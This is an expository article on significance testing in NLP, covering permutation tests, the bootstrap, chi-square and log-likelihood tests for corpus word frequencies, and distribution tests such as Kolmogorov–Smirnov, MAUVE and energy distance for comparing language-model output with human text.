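# Statistical significance tests for comparing text distributions and language models

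## What a significance test does, and what is being compared

A statistical significance test is a way to judge whether a difference in a sample of data could easily have come about by chance. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use these tests to compare both texts and scores. With two sets of text, such as a language model's output and a collection of human writing, they test whether the distributions differ or the sets only look different because each is a limited sample. With scores, they test whether a difference between systems is more than luck, for example when a new translation system beats an old one by a point on a test set.

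Either way the researcher starts from a null hypothesis, a statement set up in the hope of rejecting it. For text, it is that both samples come from the same distribution. For scores, it is that the new system is no better than the old one. Next comes a test statistic, a single number computed from the data, on which the decision rests. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, use the plain difference in score:

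δ(X) = M(A, X) − M(B, X)

Here A and B are the two systems, X is the test set and M is the measure, such as accuracy. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis H₀ is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, written Pr(δ(X) ≥ δ_observed | H₀).

The researcher chooses a threshold called the significance level, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the threshold is part of the study's design and must be set before anyone sees the data, whereas the p-value is calculated from the data.

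A significance test can produce two kinds of error. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, or Type I error, and the significance level caps its probability. Failing to reject a false null hypothesis is a Type II error. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Power rises with the amount of data, and working out how much data a study needs takes a separate calculation.

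### What a p-value is not

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. For example, suppose a laboratory tries 100 changes to a system, of which 10 help, and tests each at the 0.05 level with a power of 0.5. About 5 of the helpful changes will reach significance, and so will 4 or 5 of the 90 useless ones. Nearly half of the significant results will then be false positives, even though each has a p-value under 0.05.

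A p-value does not measure how large or important a difference is, as the American Statistical Association said in an official statement in 2016 (Wasserstein and Lazar, *The ASA Statement on p-Values*). With enough data, even a tiny difference can produce a small p-value. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) compares machine text with human text in samples of a million each, and warns in a footnote that almost every result will be significant, including trivial ones. A large p-value does not show that there is no difference, because the sample may have been too small to detect one.

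Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value calculation relies on the null hypothesis and on all the researcher's other assumptions about how the data arose and how the analysis proceeded, which most textbook definitions leave out. A small p-value is a sign that the null hypothesis or at least one of those other assumptions is wrong, but it does not identify which.

### Four things that can be sampled

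"Chance" here means that the researcher might have drawn a different sample. In language work, the sample can consist of at least four kinds of item, and the conclusions a test supports depend on which kind was sampled.

Someone who compares word use in two corpora (collections of text) is sampling documents, because the smallest unit that anyone adds to a corpus is a whole text (Mildenberger, 2023, *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*). Counting every word as a separate observation yields millions of observations, but it can make p-values misleadingly small. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the name Matilda in the prose fiction of the British National Corpus. Male authors use it 408 times and female authors 169 times, and tests that treat each word as an independent draw give p < 0.0001. But all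 408 of the male uses are in a single text, and four tests that allow for such uneven spread give p-values between 0.19 and 0.78. A test's conclusion extends to other books by male and female authors only when documents are the unit of observation.

In a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for scoring models, the sample is usually the questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that get 50 and 52 right out of the same 100 true-or-false questions. Even if neither model ever changes its answers, a different 100 questions would have produced different scores. If a model has an even chance of being right on a randomly chosen question, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a gap of 2 is unremarkable. Treating the questions as a sample lets a researcher draw conclusions about how the models would do on new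 questions of the same kind.

Language models' outputs are also usually partly random, so one prompt can lead to many answers. If a researcher samples these outputs while holding the prompts fixed, the conclusion applies only to those prompts. That can be enough, as in Wang's example of a driving test with published questions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the first but not the second.

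It is easy to read a narrow result too broadly. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, reports three runs of one model with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). The standard deviation stayed below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. As the paper acknowledges, this shows that the scores are reproducible but gives no basis for judging whether two models differ, because all three runs used the same items. The scores also had little room to vary because the model always chose the most likely next word.

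The last candidate is the training run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. They put training variation at roughly twice the ±3.4 points they expect from item sampling. The comparison is a little loose, since 7.7 is a full range and 3.4 is half of one, but the conclusion still holds when both are converted to standard deviations. The standard deviation across runs is 4.4 points, and the one from item sampling is about 1.7 if ±3.4 is a 95% margin.

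Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, though. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), which also uses three seeds, gives the 95% interval for the true standard deviation as 0.52 to 6.3 times the sample value. For the Greek model, that would be about 2.3 to 28 points. Still, without repeated runs, a researcher can draw conclusions only about the one trained model, not about the training recipe.

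Which source of variation is largest depends on the case. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, had four models answer questions in several languages. Resampling the test set gave a model's score an average standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.2 points, and resampling its answers gave 0.4 to 0.8, so leaving out either one understates the total variation. Wang typically finds that the answers contribute more variation than the choice of questions when two models are compared on the same questions. Much of the variation from question difficulty then cancels out of the difference between their scores, which helps explain why the order reverses.

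It is best to report different sources of variation separately. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* computes one set of intervals by varying the test items with the trained models fixed, and another by varying the training seed with the test set fixed. It does not interpret a difference that neither set distinguishes from noise.

### The permutation test

Once the researcher has decided what the sample is, the most transparent way to compute a p-value is a permutation test. If two groups come from the same distribution, the group labels are arbitrary, so shuffling them should not change the distribution of the test statistic. For two independent samples, the test works as follows.

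1. Compute the test statistic, for example the difference in means, on the data as they stand.
2. Pool all the values and drop the labels.
3. Split the pool into two groups of the original sizes and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat for every possible split, or for several thousand random ones.
5. Take as the p-value the share of splits with a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one.

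Suppose three sentences from one text have 4, 5 and 7 words, and three from another have 8, 9 and 12. The mean lengths are 5.33 and 9.67, a difference of 4.33. The six lengths can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Here are some of them.

| First group | Second group | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 7 (observed) | 8, 9, 12 | 4.33 |
| 4, 5, 8 | 7, 9, 12 | 3.67 |
| 4, 5, 9 | 7, 8, 12 | 3.00 |
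| … | … | … |
| 8, 9, 12 | 4, 5, 7 | −4.33 |

No other split reaches 4.33. If the researcher predicted in advance that the second text would have longer sentences, only differences in that direction count, and the one-sided p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. If a difference in either direction would have been of interest, the mirror image in the last row also counts, and the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. The two groups don't overlap at all, but comparing three sentences with three can never give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, so a two-sided test at the 0.05 level has no power with samples this small.

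The number of possible splits grows rapidly with sample size (two groups of ten allow 184,756), so in practice a computer draws splits at random. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives an example using a student's data on television advertising. Commercials averaged 9.21 minutes per half hour in ten samples of basic cable and 6.87 minutes in ten samples of premium channels. Of 9,999 random splits, 44 gave a difference larger than the observed 2.34 minutes and 5 gave an equal one. The one-sided p-value is (44 + 5 + 1)/(9,999 + 1) = 0.005. The extra 1 counts the original split, which is itself one of the possible splits, and prevents an impossible p-value of zero. For a two-sided test, Hesterberg doubles the smaller of the two one-sided p-values, giving 0.01.

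When two systems answer the same items, the researcher shuffles scores only within each item, either swapping the two systems' scores or leaving them as they are. With n items, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of swaps.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much a statistic would vary across repeated samples from the population. Collecting many fresh samples is rarely possible, so the sample in hand stands in for the population. From each group, the computer draws a new group of the same size with replacement, so some values appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the statistic on the new groups and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, which measures this variation across samples. The middle 95% of the results form a rough confidence interval, a range of values for the true difference that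 are reasonably compatible with the data.

For the television data, Hesterberg's bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.76 minutes and an interval from 0.87 to 3.84 minutes. The bootstrap results cluster around the observed difference of 2.34, whereas the permutation results cluster around zero, because only shuffling imposes the null hypothesis on the data. A researcher can use the bootstrap as a test by checking whether the interval contains zero.

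Hesterberg considers bootstrap tests generally less accurate than permutation tests, and they can go badly wrong on samples as small as the six sentences above. Any resample of 4, 5 and 7 has a mean of at most 7, and any resample of 8, 9 and 12 has a mean of at least 8, so every bootstrap difference is at least 1. The interval therefore excludes zero and the result looks significant, although the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.10 on the same data. Three sentences represent a population poorly, and Dror and colleagues give the same warning about small test sets.

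### What the tests assume

In their basic form, both procedures require observations to be drawn independently, so that knowing one does not help predict another. Dror and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true of language data. Sentences in a standard test set often come from the same article or author, and a model that gets one question about a passage right is more likely to get the others right. The permutation test also requires interchangeable labels, meaning that under the null hypothesis, swapping the labels would not change the distribution of the data.

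A parametric test assumes that the test statistic's distribution has a known form. The t-test, for instance, compares means by assuming that the difference between them, suitably scaled, follows a known bell-shaped curve. Parametric tests have more power when their assumption holds. Non-parametric tests, such as the permutation test and the bootstrap, do not assume a known form, but they still require random sampling or random assignment.

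Researchers disagree somewhat about how safe it is to rely on the normal distribution. Lijffijt and colleagues defend the t-test for word frequencies, arguing that means approach a normal distribution very fast as samples grow, even when the data are not normal. Hesterberg is much more pessimistic about skewed data, and finds that for one strongly skewed population the usual 95% interval needs about 5,000 observations before its error rate on each side is within 10% of what it should be. That is a strict standard, but word counts are often very skewed.

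### Means and whole distributions

A test can detect only the kind of difference that its statistic measures. For example, sentences of 9, 10 and 11 words might be equally common in one text, and sentences of 2, 10 and 18 words equally common in another. Both texts average 10 words per sentence, so a test that compares means has no difference to detect, however many sentences the researcher collects. A statistic that compares whole distributions can detect the difference. One such statistic is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Here the gap is 1/3, because a third of the sentences in the second text have eight words or fewer and none in the first do.

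The opposite mistake is to test whether two distributions are identical when only their means matter. Hesterberg describes a pharmaceutical company that wanted to replace an expensive measurement procedure with a cheaper one. It expected the cheaper procedure to be more variable and would accept that if the means agreed. A permutation test was the wrong tool, even with the difference in means as its statistic, because shuffling assumes the two distributions are identical, including in spread.

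Tests on the mean and on the full distribution can also disagree for real model output. In *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, one model's texts differed from human ones by only 0.134 words in average length, on an average of about 57, and a permutation test on the means found no significant difference. For the same model and generation method, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full distribution of lengths gave a p-value far below 0.001, though the test statistic was only 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1.

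## Word frequencies in two corpora

In 1982 Knut Hofland and Stig Johansson compared a million words of British English with a million of American English, and marked each word whose frequencies differed by more than chance would explain. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, still make this kind of comparison. The usual tests start from a two-by-two table, built from counts such as 60 occurrences of a word in one corpus and 30 in another of the same size.

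| | Corpus 1 | Corpus 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| All other words | 999,940 | 999,970 | 1,999,910 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

The null hypothesis is that the word has the same rate in both corpora. The 90 occurrences should then split evenly, so the expected count is 45 in each. Pearson's chi-square test takes the gap between the observed count O and the expected count E in each of the four cells, and adds the gaps up like this:

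χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Each cell in the top row contributes 15²/45 = 5, and the bottom row contributes almost nothing, so χ² = 10.0. The log-likelihood ratio, G², compares how probable the counts are if each corpus has its own rate with how probable they are if both share one. Leaving out the bottom row, which is again negligible, it comes to:

G² = 2 Σ O ln(O / E) = 2 [60 ln(60/45) + 30 ln(30/45)] ≈ 10.2

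If the null hypothesis is true and every word is an independent draw, both statistics roughly follow the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so each exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Values of 10.0 and 10.2 correspond to p-values of 0.0016 and 0.0014.

### Why Dunning preferred G²

The two statistics agree here because the word is fairly common. *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) recommended G² for rarer words. The chi-square test treats a word's count as the number of heads in a long series of biased coin flips and approximates that number with a normal curve. The approximation is usually good when the expected count is above 5, but far below that it greatly underestimates the probability of rare events. If a word's expected count in 100 words of text is 0.1, the true probability of seeing it at least once is 0.095, but the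 normal curve gives 0.0022, about 40 times too small. This problem matters in practice because words that occur less than once in 50,000 make up 20–30% of typical English newswire.

Dunning tried chi-square and G² on 31,777 words of text from the Union Bank of Switzerland, looking for pairs of adjacent words that occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. Of 2,693 pairs, only 11 were common enough for chi-square to apply, and all 11 contained "the". Chi-square gave a score of 31,777 to "sees posibilities", a misspelled pair that occurs once, and 525 to "the swiss", which occurs 110 times. G² ranked "the swiss" first, with a score of 271. A pair that occurs once, made of words that occur nowhere else, gets a G² of only about 23.

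G² improves the approximation for rare words but still treats the words in a text as independent trials, like coin flips. Dunning conceded that they are not independent, but argued that the dependence falls off rapidly with distance. That argument is hard to reconcile with Kenneth Church's finding, cited in *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests for analysing vocabulary differences* (Bestgen, 2017), that once a word has occurred in a text, it is far more likely to occur again than it was to occur the first time.

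### Sixty occurrences in one document

Suppose each corpus in the example consists of 500 documents of 2,000 words each. All 60 occurrences in the first corpus are in a single document, while the 30 in the second are in 30 different documents. The table is the same, so χ² is still 10.0 and G² is still 10.2.

A permutation test that shuffles whole documents between the corpora gives a two-sided p-value of 1. Whichever corpus receives the document with 60 occurrences has at least 60, and the other has at most 30, so every shuffle produces a difference at least as large as the observed one. A t-test on the counts per document gives a p-value of about 0.62. If the 60 occurrences had been in 60 separate documents, the permutation test would have given a p-value of about 0.001, close to the chi-square result. The chi-square p-value in the original example was small because the test assumed that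 the 60 occurrences were independent.

The name "Matilda" and the word "thalidomide" are real examples of this. When Michael Oakes and Malcolm Farrow used the chi-square test to compare corpora of English from five countries in 2007, "thalidomide" came out as one of the most typical words of British English, although all 55 occurrences were in one text. Bestgen points out that Fisher's exact test, which computes the probability for a two-by-two table without approximation, has the same weakness because it also requires independent observations.

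### Is the null hypothesis always false?

Kilgarriff (1996), in *Comparing word frequencies across corpora*, called chi-square inappropriate for this purpose and proposed the Mann–Whitney (Wilcoxon rank-sum) test, which ranks the documents from both corpora by how often the word occurs in each and compares the ranks in the two corpora. Kilgarriff (2005) went further in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, arguing that people never choose words at random, so a null hypothesis that assumes randomness is never true. Whether a test rejects it then depends only on the amount of data, and corpora usually contain enough to reject it.

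Kilgarriff took the 820 written texts of at least 20,000 words in the British National Corpus and randomly assigned half to each of two corpora, so any difference between the two was arbitrary. For each word he computed the contribution of a single cell to χ². If individual words had been scattered at random, this contribution would average 0.5 and exceed 3.94 for only one word in 200. For the ten most common words it averaged 18.76, and the average stayed above 3.94 in every frequency band down to roughly the ten-thousandth word. Kilgarriff concluded that most of the common words that Hofland and Johansson had marked as British or American were marked only because language isn't random, and that a repeat with new texts might well reverse some of those labels.

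The experiment is a strong case against using chi-square on word counts, but it does not show that every null hypothesis about language is false. Texts were assigned to the two corpora at random, so the null hypothesis that the two sets of *documents* came from the same population was true by construction. Chi-square rejected the hypothesis that the individual words were distributed at random. Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, makes a similar objection, although he is critical of these tests. He argues that a test needs the sampled items to be a random selection, and that it does not matter that writers choose their words deliberately.

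Part of Kilgarriff's argument still holds. British and American writers probably differ at least slightly in their use of almost any word, but that is only the familiar problem that large samples make trivial differences statistically significant.

### Tests that count documents

Lijffijt and colleagues used random splits like Kilgarriff's to evaluate six significance tests. They took the first 2,000 words of each prose fiction text in the British National Corpus and assigned 200 texts at random to each of two corpora. They repeated this 500 times and ran every test on each of 3,302 words that occurred at least 50 times. Because the null hypothesis was true, a sound test should have given p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% of them below 0.05, 10% below 0.10 and so on. For each word and test, they checked whether the 500 p-values deviated from this even spread.

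| Test | What it treats as independent | Words with unevenly spread p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | Words | 57.6% |
| G² | Words | 65% |
| Inter-arrival time | Gaps between occurrences of the word | 16.3% |
| t-test, Wilcoxon rank-sum, bootstrap | Documents | 3.6–4.8% |

These percentages are the shares of words for which a test's p-values were unreliable, not false positive rates. For chi-square and G², these words included very common, evenly spread ones, whereas for the three document-level tests they were all infrequent and concentrated in few texts.

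Lijffijt and colleagues identified the cause in a second experiment by assigning individual words to the two corpora at random, which broke up the documents. The share of words whose p-values were systematically too low fell to 0% for chi-square and 3.9% for G². Both tests therefore work roughly as intended on individually shuffled words, but real corpora are made up of documents.

In *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora*, Bestgen (2014) counted false positives directly by shuffling texts among the five national corpora that Oakes and Farrow had used. At a significance level of about two in a billion, only about ten of the 10,000 shuffles should have produced any significant words, but all of them did, with an average of 577 words per shuffle. Oakes and Farrow had tried to prevent false positives by discarding words concentrated in a small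 part of a corpus, but the average was still 170 under their rule. The real corpora gave 1,050 significant words under the same rule, so roughly 16% of those may be due to chance.

Switching to document-level tests on real corpora removes many findings, but not all. When Lijffijt and colleagues compared fiction by men and by women, chi-square indicated that men use "I", "back", "down", "out" and "up" significantly more often. The bootstrap p-value for "I" was 0.52, and none of the other four words was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A reader relying on chi-square could easily have inferred a male interest in spatial direction. The bootstrap still identified 74 very common words that differed, including "she", which women used 19,609 times per million words and men 7,948 times.

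Bestgen's 2017 paper gives some idea of how many of the lost findings were real. It compares British and American writing from the early 1990s, using 500 extracts from each, and then checks each significant word against two much larger corpora, one British and one American. A word passes if the larger corpora show a difference in the same direction. At a significance level of one in a million, the results were as follows.

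| Test | Significant words | Confirmed in the larger corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 577 | 481 (83%) |
| G² | 805 | 654 (81%) |
| Wilcoxon rank-sum | 122 | 121 (99%) |
| Permutation test on document frequencies | 104 | 103 (99%) |

One of chi-square's failures was "male", which occurred 177 times in the American extracts and 89 times in the British ones, a difference that the larger corpora did not confirm. The 83% overstates chi-square's accuracy, because a spurious difference has an even chance of pointing the same way in the larger corpora. With 96 failures, about 96 other spurious differences probably passed by chance, so roughly a third of chi-square's 577 words may be spurious. That would still leave some 385 real differences, three times as many as the Wilcoxon test detected. The document-level tests are trustworthy at this threshold, but they have less power to detect real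 differences.

A researcher who likes G² as a measure can still use it as the test statistic in a permutation test on documents, as Mildenberger proposes. The test is difficult to run at very small significance levels. Bestgen calculates that Oakes and Farrow's threshold would require about 510 million shuffles. Small corpora are even harder to test, and Lijffijt and colleagues limit their advice to comparisons with at least 100 texts in each corpus.

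### The sample is still not random

Koplenig objects to testing even with these repairs, because a document-level test still requires random sampling and a corpus is not a random sample of a language. The best-known defence of treating it as one is Evert's *How Random is a Corpus?* (2006), which compares a language to a gigantic library. The choice of books can be random even though the sentences in them are not.

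Koplenig replies that nobody could build the library or sample from it fairly. Most speech goes unrecorded, and people talk differently when they know they are being recorded. Shopping lists and love letters seldom reach a corpus. It is not even clear what the library should contain, for example whether a bestseller should count once or once for every copy sold.

Corpus builders usually aim for balance instead, including a wide range of text types, but nobody knows the true proportions. In an example Koplenig quotes from Evert, the British National Corpus is about 10% speech and has 12.1 passives per thousand words in its written part and 4.2 in its spoken part, which gives 11.2 overall. If the true proportion of speech were about 90%, the figure would be about 5. No standard error computed from the corpus would reflect an error that large, because resampling the documents reproduces the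 same mixture.

So resampling documents accounts for the dependence between words but does not correct for how the documents were selected. Koplenig agrees that it handles the dependence and recommends such methods for describing a corpus accurately, but insists that "a biased sample is a biased sample". He wants replication instead of significance tests, meaning that a result from one corpus should predict what happens in another. He does accept a test when someone draws a random sample from a large corpus and generalises only to that corpus.

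This is right, but "abandon testing" seems too strong a conclusion. Bestgen's check against larger corpora was a replication of the kind Koplenig asks for, and almost all the words that passed the document-level tests also passed this check. A significant permutation test can also be interpreted without an imaginary library, as showing only that a random division of these documents would rarely produce a difference this large. Koplenig himself seems to have felt the need for such a test. In *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora* (2019), he repeats that classical tests are inappropriate, then proposes a new test for judging whether a difference between corpora is more than chance.

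### Human and model vocabulary

The same choice of unit arises in recent work on words that language models use more often than people do. Some of this work involves no significance test. For example, *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that two OpenAI models use words such as "camaraderie" and "tapestry" at more than 100 times the human rate. When the ratio is that large, the choice of test hardly matters, provided the occurrences come from many texts.

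*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) tests whether the 20 content words that a GPT model most overuses in each language became more common in news between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. The chi-square table compares occurrences of those 20 words with occurrences of all other words in the corpus. The results were significant in all 34 languages, even with the significance level divided by 34 to allow for the number of tests. The paper notes that large samples probably contributed, but sample size is not the only problem, since Kilgarriff also found "significant" differences between random halves of a single corpus. The paper's baseline, 20 words that the model and human writers use about equally often, would provide more persuasive evidence if those words changed much less over the same years.

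Other studies use the document as the unit of analysis. *LLM or Human?* (2026) computes its measures for each research abstract separately and compares human and model abstracts with Mann–Whitney tests. *Large Language Models Penetration in Scholarly Writing and Peer Review* (2025) uses the share of texts in which a word appears at all, so a text that repeats a word 60 times counts once. In the example above, the word would appear in 1 of 500 documents in the first corpus and 30 of 500 in the second, which reverses the direction of the difference. This measure limits the influence of a single odd document but ignores how often a model uses a word within each text. The study also pairs each human text with a model's version of it, but its method builds on a t-test for two separate samples. Topic words tend to appear in both versions, so a paired test could probably detect weaker preferences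 from the same texts.

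## Machine-generated text against human text

A language model could match human word frequencies exactly and still write texts that are all much too short. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, by Clara Meister and Ryan Cotterell, uses significance tests to look for such differences between machine and human text on six properties. The models it tests date from 2021 and are tiny by current standards, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but the method works for any model that produces text.

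Perplexity is a standard score for language models. A researcher runs the model over human text it was not trained on and records the probability it gave to each actual next word. A perplexity of 24 means that the model predicted the next word about as well as a random guess among 24 words, so lower is better. Because all the text is human, perplexity gives only indirect evidence about the model's own writing.

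### Six properties

| Property | What the researcher records | One observation is |
|---|---|---|
| Rank–frequency | How often the most common word occurs, the second most common, and so on | A word |
| Unigram distribution | The share of all words that each particular word makes up | A word |
| Type–token | The number of different words in a text of a given length | A text |
| Length | The number of words in a text | A text |
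| Stopwords | The share of a text made up of words such as "that" and "so" | A text |
| Symbols | The share of a text made up of numbers and punctuation | A text |

Zipf's law describes the rank–frequency relationship. The frequency of the kth most common word is roughly proportional to 1/kˢ, with s close to 1 in natural language, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first. The law does not specify which word holds which rank, so swapping "the" and "tapestry" throughout a corpus would change the unigram distribution but not the rank–frequency curve. Heaps' law describes the type–token relationship. The number of different words in a text of length l grows in proportion to lᵝ, with β below 1, so a text twice as long has less than twice the vocabulary.

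A test on either of the first two properties has the same weakness as chi-square if it treats words from one text as independent.

### Three tests

Meister and Cotterell use a permutation test to compare means, and add two tests on whole distributions. One uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of texts in the two sets with a value of x or less. When both samples come from the same distribution, D follows a known distribution, so the researcher can look up a threshold instead of estimating it by shuffling. A one-sample version compares a set of texts with a theoretical curve, such as Zipf's law.

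Particular words have no natural order, so the unigram distribution has no cumulative version. The third test uses the total variation distance, which statisticians usually define as half the sum of the differences over all words:

TV = ½ Σ |p₁(w) − p₂(w)|

The formula in the published paper instead takes the largest difference on any single word, max |p₁(w) − p₂(w)|, which is a much weaker measure than the usual distance. If two texts each use 1,000 words equally often and have no words in common, the usual distance is 1, the maximum, but the printed formula gives 0.001. The difference on one word can't exceed the higher of its frequencies in the two texts, so only very common words can produce a large value. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the unigram distances in the paper are lower bounds on the usual ones.

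No general formula gives the distribution of this distance under the null hypothesis, so Meister and Cotterell obtain it by shuffling. The shuffled and observed values come from the same statistic, so the test is valid with either formula. However, the printed formula has little power against many small differences, such as a slight overuse of several thousand rare words.

### One perplexity, three ways of writing

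The study trained four neural models on English Wikipedia: two transformers (the design behind today's large language models), a convolutional network and an LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. They had between 59 million and 315 million parameters. A fifth model, the trigram model, counts which words follow each pair of words in the training data. The study compared each set of a million generated texts with a million Wikipedia texts that the models had not been trained on.

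The study generated text in three ways. Random sampling draws each next word according to the model's probabilities. Nucleus sampling first discards unlikely words, keeping the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. Beam sampling works on five partial texts at a time, draws five continuations of each, and keeps the five most probable of the 25.

Under random and nucleus sampling, the neural models' text lengths were close to human ones, with KS distances between 0.014 and 0.051. Under beam sampling, the distances were about 0.48 to 0.52, which means that for some length, the percentages of machine and human texts no longer than it differed by around 50 points. Perplexity is calculated from the model's probabilities and does not depend on the sampling method, so it could not have revealed this difference.

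Perplexity was also a poor predictor of which model had the most human-like statistics. The LSTM had the worst perplexity of the four models, 49.3, compared with 23.5 for the best transformer, yet its texts matched the human distributions of length, stopwords and symbols surprisingly well. Nucleus sampling followed the human type–token relationship more closely than random sampling did.

Comparing machine text directly with human text is more informative than comparing it with a theoretical curve such as Zipf's law. Even the human text was at a KS distance of 0.148 from its own fitted Zipf curve, measured over the 10,000 most common words. The trigram model under beam sampling produced the text that followed a power law most closely, but that text was also the worst to read. A machine text that fails a test against Zipf's law may therefore be no less human-like than Wikipedia.

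### Effect size in a sample of a million

Every KS and total variation test against human text rejected the null hypothesis with a tiny p-value. Meister and Cotterell expected this, and say they included the tests for researchers who cannot generate as many texts. With n texts on each side, such a researcher would reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the KS statistic D exceeded about 1.36 × √(2/n).

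| Texts per side | 5% threshold for D | D = 0.014 | D = 0.051 | D = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | Not significant | Not significant | Significant |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | Not significant | Not significant | Significant |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | Not significant | Significant | Significant |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | Significant | Significant | Significant |

With a thousand texts per side, none of the distances for random and nucleus sampling would reach the threshold, while beam sampling would fail the test with only about 20. (The observed distance varies from sample to sample, so a true distance of 0.051 would still cross the threshold fairly often with a thousand texts.)

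D is an effect size, so it measures how large a difference is rather than how sure we are that it exists. With a million texts, D is the only useful result, because the p-values for D values of 0.014 and 0.48 both lead to rejecting the null hypothesis, although the first difference is too small for a reader to notice and the second is enormous.

With small samples, D is hard to interpret without the threshold. Two samples of a thousand texts from the same source will typically be about 0.04 apart, so a researcher who reported a distance of 0.04 without a significance test could easily mistake noise for a small difference.

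### Entropy and MAUVE

Some methods summarise the text as a whole instead of measuring chosen properties such as length or stopwords. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on entropy, which is closely related to perplexity. The test trains a small language model on part of both collections, computes the average negative log-probability per word for each remaining document, and compares the two groups' averages much as a t-test would. In one simulated setting it had a power of 0.77, against 0.34 to 0.39 for three other tests.

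The null hypothesis here is only that both collections are equally predictable. Sports and business reports could be equally predictable and share little vocabulary, so a large p-value is weak evidence that two collections are alike. The test also rejects a little too often on real text. Xu and colleagues drew both samples of 500 news articles from the same category and set a target false positive rate of 5%. The actual rate was 5.5% to 7.0% for the basic version and 7.9% to 9.9% for a version that gains power by combining ten random splits of the data.

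MAUVE, a widely used measure of the gap between machine and human text, reports an effect size but no p-value.

1. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near each other.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the pooled human and machine embeddings into groups.
3. The shares of human texts in each group form a distribution P, and the shares of machine texts form a distribution Q.
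4. The software compares P and Q with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for values of λ between 0 and 1. Each mixture gives one point on a curve, and the score is the area under the curve.

The comparison in the last step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when one distribution gives a high probability to something the other makes unlikely. Measuring it from both P and Q accounts for two kinds of failure: producing text that people would hardly ever write, such as endless repetition, and never producing some kinds of text that people do write. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) also covers estimates that replace the clusters with nearest neighbours or a classifier.

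The *MAUVE* software documentation advises using the score only to compare models, because the absolute number depends on the settings. *Update the description in README*, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives 0.88 to 0.94 as the range in the original paper and recommends at least 500 to 1,000 texts for each distribution. Because that range is narrow, a reader needs to know how much a score would change with a new sample of texts or a different random start for the clustering, which the score alone doesn't show. Resampling the texts with the bootstrap would give an estimate, and a researcher who wanted a p-value could use MAUVE as the test statistic in a permutation test.

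### Two-sample tests on embeddings

Other researchers test embeddings directly. One common statistic is the energy distance:

E = 2 × (mean distance between the sets) − (mean distance within set 1) − (mean distance within set 2)

Energy distance (E) also works on ordinary numbers. For the sentence lengths 4, 5 and 7 against 8, 9 and 12, the mean distance is 4.33 between the two samples, 1.33 within the first and 1.78 within the second, counting each point's zero distance from itself. E is twice the between-sample mean minus the two within-sample means, or about 5.56. With embeddings, the distances are between lists of numbers, and a permutation test gives the p-value.

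The choice of distance affects which differences the test can detect. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) includes code for this test that uses cosine distance by default, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. With cosine distance, the formula reduces to scaling each embedding to length one and taking the squared distance between the two averages, so the test cannot detect any difference that leaves those averages unchanged. The code also leaves the original split out of its p-value calculation, so it can return an impossible p-value of zero, which Hesterberg's extra 1 prevents.

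Park, Choi and Jeon (2025), in *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?*, used an energy test and several others to compare human text with GPT-3.5's paraphrases of it. The human text was 32,084 reviews of Manhattan hotels and three sets of single sentences, one from news articles and two from collections of questions. They generated paraphrases of each of the four datasets at five temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is), which gave 20 comparisons. The difference was significant in all 20 by the energy test.

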